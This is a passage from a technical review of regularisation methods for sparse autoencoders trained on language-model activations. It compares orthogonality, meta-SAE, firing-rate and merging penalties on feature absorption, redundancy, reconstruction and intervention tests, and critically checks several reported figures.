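| Gemma, Matryoshka | 0.811 | 0.148 | 0.015 |
| Llama, BatchTopK | 0.769 | 0.327 | 0.148 |
| Llama, OrtSAE | 0.762 | 0.107 | 0.070 |
| Llama, Matryoshka | 0.722 | 0.149 | 0.022 |

OrtSAE reconstructed inputs almost as well as BatchTopK and did much better on absorption, though not as well as the Matryoshka SAE. Computing the penalty on every fifth step, with five times the weight, added 11% to the training time with eight chunks and 4% with 64. But smaller chunks miss more neighbours. The average cosine similarity between a feature and its nearest neighbour rose from 0.10 with four chunks to 0.20 with 64, and absorption rose too.

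The penalty may only partly reduce absorption, because absorbed directions need not be very similar. The "short" latent described earlier, for example, had a cosine of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction. In OrtSAE, the cosine between a latent and its closest neighbor averages about 0.11, so 0.12 would hardly stand out.

Korznikov and colleagues also report that OrtSAE finds "9% more distinct features". The 9% is the share of OrtSAE's latents that had a cosine below 0.2 with every latent in a BatchTopK SAE. Only 1.5% of the BatchTopK SAE's latents were that different from every OrtSAE latent. Gemma 2 2B's activation vectors have 2,304 dimensions, so a random direction's best match among 65,536 others would typically have a cosine of only about 0.09. A dead latent pointing in an arbitrary direction would therefore look distinct. In a later test by another team, 4.6% of OrtSAE's latents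 were dead, compared with 0.06% for BatchTopK. If the count includes dead latents, they could account for much of the difference.

### Encoders that ignore other latents

Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, penalise overlap between one latent's encoder and another's decoder. Their SAE has top-level latents for general concepts such as "dog", each with its own small SAE for variants such as breeds. A breed can be active only when "dog" is. For $m$ top-level latents with encoder matrix $E$ and decoder matrix $D$, the *bi-orthogonality* penalty is

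$$L_{\text{ortho}} = \frac{\|ED-\mathrm{diag}(ED)\|_F}{m^2-m},$$

where the Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. If every off-diagonal entry were zero, passing the SAE's output through its encoder again would produce no interference between latents. The penalty detects the overlap in the earlier example, because the "blue square" encoder has a dot product of 1 with the "blue" decoder.

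The term was meant to prevent redundancy, such as several latents for "dog", but Muchane and colleagues are unsure whether it does. They compared versions with and without it on the vectors that Gemma 2 2B uses to score output tokens, and saw no obvious difference in the features they inspected. The term did keep the share of dead latents well under 1% when they trained on the model's activations, so they used it instead of an auxiliary loss.

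The penalty may have had so little visible effect because it was so small. With 16,384 top-level latents and typical off-diagonal entries of 0.02, the formula gives about 0.000001, which is then multiplied by a weight of 0.1. The inputs have length one, so almost any change in reconstruction would outweigh the penalty. Even with the norm squared, the weighted penalty would be only 0.00004.

The hierarchical SAE as a whole reduced one kind of redundancy. Muchane and colleagues translated 1,000 English sentences and compared the eight most active latents on the last token in each language. English and French shared about 3.1 of the eight in an ordinary SAE and 3.8 in the hierarchical one. The two SAEs differed in their whole architecture, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty.

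### Penalising latents that decompose into others

Pairwise penalties can miss a latent that combines several others. Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, addresses this by training a meta-SAE alongside the main SAE and penalising decoder directions that the meta-SAE reconstructs easily. If $\hat d_i$ is the meta-SAE's reconstruction of $d_i$, the penalty is

$$\frac{\lambda_2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\exp\left(-\frac{\|d_i-\hat d_i\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

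For a direction of length one and $\sigma^2=1$, the exponential is 1 when the reconstruction is perfect, 0.61 when the squared error is half the squared length, and 0.37 when the reconstruction recovers nothing. Training alternates between ten steps for the main SAE and five for the meta-SAE, so the meta-SAE keeps adapting as the directions change. The penalty may still be small for an isolated pair of copies, because Levinson's meta-SAE had 1,800 latents for 20,480 directions and so had to favour patterns that many directions share.

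Levinson tested nine settings of the penalty on layer 20 of GPT-2 Large and compared them with an SAE trained without it. The chosen setting, $\lambda_2=0.3$ and $\sigma^2=1$, reduced the average absolute correlation between the firing of two latents by 7.5% but raised the squared reconstruction error by 9.3%. Replacing the network's activations with this SAE's reconstructions increased the network's prediction loss by 3.1%, compared with 2.5% for the ordinary SAE. At $\lambda_2=1$, reconstruction was much worse and the correlations rose.

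The 7.5% reduction may overstate the effect. The ordinary SAE in the comparison had an average correlation of 0.00227, but four other ordinary SAEs averaged about 0.00215, with a spread of 0.00001. A 7.5% reduction from 0.00227 gives 0.00210, which is 2.3% below the average of those four. Unless Levinson measured the two sets differently, much of the gain comes from an unusually high baseline.

Levinson also had a language model judge how well a description of each latent identified its real activations, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 is chance. The average score rose from 0.230 to 0.248, although only 51.6% of matched latents improved. On Gemma 2 9B, one setting had a clear gain of 8.6%, but those SAEs had not finished training, and Levinson calls the result directional.

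The examples look like feature splitting. An ordinary SAE had one latent for the word "too", with a score of 0.727. The penalised SAE had one latent for "too hot" and another for "me too", with scores of 0.681 and 0.174. Separating two meanings is useful if the network treats them differently, but here both new latents were harder to describe than the original.

### Targets for how often latents fire

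None of these penalties requires a latent to fire. *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (Ayonrinde, 2024) treats activation as a matching problem between tokens and latents. TopK keeps the $k$ strongest latents for each token. A Feature Choice SAE instead keeps the strongest tokens for each latent, up to a quota similar to Makhzani and Frey's batch quota. Some tokens can then activate more latents than others, which helps when they are harder to reconstruct.

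The quotas follow a power law because equal quotas would cause the splitting and mixing described earlier for groups of unequal size. An auxiliary loss, *aux_zipf_loss*, also extends AuxK from dead latents to those that fire less often than the power law predicts. Ayonrinde reports fewer dead latents and lower reconstruction error at the same sparsity. These results measure latent use and reconstruction, not redundancy, and two copies of a latent with adjacent quotas could still satisfy the rule.

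A power law can set quotas that are impossible to meet. Suppose an SAE has 16,384 latents and an average L0 of 40, and each latent's quota is proportional to one over its rank. The least-used latent would fire on about 0.024% of tokens, a tenth of an equal share. The top latent would have to fire 3.9 times per token, but a latent can fire at most once per token. A workable law has to be flatter or cap the largest quotas.

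Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, control how often latents fire by adjusting their biases. Their method, *group bias adaptation*, divides the latents into groups with different target firing rates. Training lowers a latent's bias if it fires more often than its target and raises the bias if it fires too rarely. Földiák's thresholds work on the same principle, but having several groups allows for both common and rare features.

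Chen and colleagues prove that a simpler form of bias adaptation recovers every underlying feature when the data come from their statistical model, in which each activation vector is a sparse mixture of those features. Most SAE methods have no such guarantee. But the proof relies on that model's assumptions about the data and doesn't cover the grouped version, which they tested on language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. The bias rule by itself doesn't compare latents, so two copies of the same latent satisfy it if each fires at its target rate.

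### Denoising and multiple experts

Pan and colleagues, whose diversity measures appeared earlier, train SAEs to denoise activations corrupted by dropout. They report in their poster that only 85% of the latents in a TopK SAE are unique. If the other 15% were pairs of duplicates, deleting one latent from each pair, or 7.5% of all latents, would remove the redundancy.

Dropout's effect on redundancy depends on where it is applied. Dropping hidden units rewards duplicate units, as the earlier calculation showed. Dropping input entries makes a latent unreliable if it relies on only a few of them, so training favours encoders that use many. This may make latents more robust, but it doesn't directly penalise two latents for learning the same pattern.

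*Beyond Redundancy* studies SAEs made up of several smaller SAEs, called experts, with a router that sends each token to some of them. This saves computation but encourages duplication, because every expert that handles ordinary English may learn its own latent for "the". The paper's SAE activates several experts at once and rescales part of their features to make them more varied. The paper reports 24% lower reconstruction error and 99% less redundancy than existing multi-expert SAEs.

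The 99% reduction is in the share of latents whose closest neighbour has a cosine above 0.9. The paper's plots of similarity show smaller reductions. A threshold can produce this gap. If training lowered every latent's closest cosine from 0.92 to 0.88, this share would fall by 100% but the similarity would fall by only about 4%. The baseline is also earlier multi-expert SAEs, which duplicate features partly because of their routing, so removing those copies doesn't show an advantage over an ordinary SAE.

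### Merging fragments instead of separating them

Latents with similar directions may be fragments of one feature that take turns firing, which L1 and TopK do not discourage. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, use a penalty that looks across a batch. Let $A_j$ be latent $j$'s row of the activation matrix for the batch, $j^*$ its closest neighbour by decoder direction, and $\rho_j$ their cosine similarity, or zero if it is negative. For $h$ latents, the penalty is

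$$L_{\text{C2R}} = \frac{1}{h}\sum_{j=1}^{h}\rho_j^2\,\big(\|A_j\|_2+\|A_{j^*}\|_2\big).$$

Suppose a pattern appears at strength 1 on four examples. If one latent covers all four, its row of activations has length 2. If two latents cover two examples each, their rows each have length 1.41, for a total of 2.83. L1 is 4 in both cases. Penalizing the sum of lengths therefore favors merging the two latents, whereas L1 does not. The gate $\rho_j^2$ exempts latents with unrelated directions.

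The sum of lengths does not discourage copies that fire together. If two latents both fire at 0.5 on all four examples, each row has length 1, and the total is 2, the same as for a single latent firing at 1. L1 is also equal in the two cases. Only the gate can discourage such copies, by pushing their directions apart. C2R thus contains an orthogonality penalty as well as a merging penalty.

The gate also matters for absorption. Take 100 examples in which "starts with S" appears alone 20 times and with "short" 5 times, and let the "short" latent absorb a fraction $\alpha$ of the general feature:

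| Fraction absorbed | L1 | Sum of row lengths | Sum multiplied by $\rho^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 7.24 | 0 |
| 1/3 | 28.6 | 7.07 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 27.1 | 7.63 | 3.82 |

Full absorption is best under L1, absorbing a third of the feature is best under the sum of lengths alone, and no absorption is best only when the gate is added. Jin and colleagues prove that the sum without the gate rises with absorption once $\alpha$ passes a threshold. In their SAEs, 88.1% of the absorption pairs they examined were past this threshold. At the median ratio they report, the threshold is about 0.10, so the sum alone would leave some absorption in place.

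Merging also requires fragments to appear in the same batch. With batches of 2,048 tokens, a concept found on one token in 100,000 appears at least twice in only about one batch in 5,000. C2R should therefore merge fragments of common concepts much more effectively than fragments of rare ones.

Merging is appropriate when two latents have the same effect on the network. The article and possessive latents that Zhang and Wang examined are good candidates for merging, because adding either direction changed the model's output in nearly the same way. Pushing them apart could make one represent whatever distinguishes their contexts, but if that distinction doesn't matter, the latent that moved has nothing useful to represent nearby.

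Separating two latents is appropriate when the direction of one contains a component that the other should represent. For example, a latent for Siamese cats that has absorbed the "cat" feature should lose that component. Merging it with the cat latent would discard the information about breed.

Neither remedy suits directions that overlap in the network itself, such as those of two dog breeds, or latents that tile a curve. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that C2R may suppress distinct features whose directions are moderately aligned. Matching Pursuit SAEs avoid a global penalty. *From Flat to Hierarchical* describes how they select latents in sequence, so that each reconstructs what the earlier ones left over. The selected latents therefore tend to cover different parts of the input, even if the dictionary contains similar directions.

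### Gains beyond the penalised quantity

A penalty on cosine similarity should lower cosine similarity, so that result alone is weak evidence that the penalty improves the autoencoder. The meta-SAE score is only slightly more independent of the penalty, because well-separated directions are harder to build from a small shared dictionary. Measures of absorption and interpretability, along with intervention tests, are better evidence.

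Jin and colleagues independently tested OrtSAE, training it as a baseline on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The absorption and cosine figures below are averages over five random seeds, and the ranges are 95% confidence intervals. *Cue removal* measures how well deleting latents removes a misleading cue, such as gender, from a profession classifier. *Targeted effect* measures whether deleting latents affects only the intended class.

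| SAE | Absorption | Closest cosine | Cue removal | Targeted effect | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.191 ± 0.024 | 0.333 | 0.035 | 0.005 | 0.06% |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 ± 0.020 | 0.104 | 0.086 | 0.006 | 4.61% |
| C2R | 0.066 ± 0.019 | 0.099 | 0.105 | 0.023 | 0.90% |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 ± 0.007 | 0.187 | 0.117 | 0.037 | 0.10% |

Jin and colleagues found that OrtSAE reduced absorption by 57%, close to the original claim of 65%. It also reduced absorption relative to BatchTopK when they changed the layer, training text or amount of training, and when they used Llama 3 8B or Qwen3 8B. They were promoting a competing method, C2R, so they had little reason to exaggerate OrtSAE's benefits. C2R's advantage over OrtSAE is less certain, because the two confidence intervals for absorption overlap and no other team's results are available for comparison.

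Cosine similarity between the closest features was nearly twice as high in Matryoshka SAEs as in OrtSAE, but Matryoshka SAEs had less than half the absorption and did best on both intervention tests. Spreading directions as far apart as possible is therefore not the most effective way to reduce absorption or improve intervention results. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed less well, however, scoring 0.9597 for preserving the model's output distribution, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.9615 for OrtSAE and 0.9628 for C2R.

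Other measures barely changed. Korznikov and colleagues found that OrtSAE matched BatchTopK on classification using a few latents, on automated interpretability scores, and on RAVEL, which tests whether changing one attribute of a city leaves its other attributes unchanged. C2R also had little effect on interpretability or RAVEL. None of these tests measures how well adding a latent's direction steers generated text.

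C2R needs all its parts to avoid damaging the SAE. When Jin and colleagues applied the penalty to all pairs instead of only to closest neighbours, the output score fell to 0.944 and the average cosine similarity between closest neighbours rose to 0.57. Without the gate, the output score fell to 0.844. In both cases absorption was lower than with the full method, so a low absorption rate can accompany a much worse dictionary.

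### Agreement across random seeds

If a term helps an SAE find features that the network uses, SAEs trained from different seeds should agree more. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* found that latents matched across seeds fall into two groups: those with a close counterpart in the other SAE, and "orphans", whose assigned partner is nearly unrelated. Many orphans are still interpretable, so a latent without a close counterpart isn't necessarily noise. One training run may miss features that another finds.

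The published tests of OrtSAE and C2R don't settle whether these methods improve agreement between SAEs trained from different seeds. The five runs by Jin and colleagues show that average scores are stable, but two SAEs can have the same absorption rate and different latents. Korznikov and colleagues compared latents across SAEs trained by different methods and found that 9% had no counterpart. Some of these could be latents that a change of seed alone would leave unmatched, and comparing two OrtSAEs from different seeds would show how many.

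*Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders* (Marks, Paren and colleagues, 2024) introduces *Mutual Feature Regularization*, which trains several SAEs in parallel with an objective that rewards them for learning similar features. On synthetic data, features that several SAEs had learned were more likely to match the true ones, and the method helped SAEs recover the true features. On GPT-2 Small, it reduced reconstruction loss by up to 21%.

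This approach rewards similarity between features in different SAEs, whereas OrtSAE penalises similarity between features in the same SAE. The two aims are compatible, since two SAEs could learn the same dictionary without any duplicate features in it. But once training rewards agreement between SAEs, that agreement is no longer independent evidence that the features are real. SAEs trained together can converge on the same mistake, and duplicates in one can match duplicates in the other. The results on synthetic data are more convincing because the true features are known.

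Reproducibility can improve without greater diversity or fuller use of the latents. The weight penalty of Jedryszek and Crook made live latents much more reproducible, but it left most latents unused and decoder directions about as similar to one another as before.

### Use in released SAEs

Widely used SAE releases have mostly relied on methods other than diversity and coverage terms. Bloom's SAEs for GPT-2 Small used an L1 penalty, decoder directions of length one, and ghost gradients for inactive latents. Google's Gemma Scope used JumpReLU, which learns a firing threshold for each latent, and penalised L0 directly. Neither release penalised similar directions. Gemma Scope 2, released in 2025, adopted Matryoshka training.

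Terms that keep latents in use are more common than orthogonality penalties, and AuxK and similar losses are standard in TopK training. These losses act only on dead latents and set no target for how often the others fire. Orthogonality penalties add between 4% and 11% to training time, which is probably too little to explain their absence. A stronger reason to hesitate is that Matryoshka SAEs do better than OrtSAE on absorption and intervention tests, while OrtSAE's main advantage is more accurate reconstruction.
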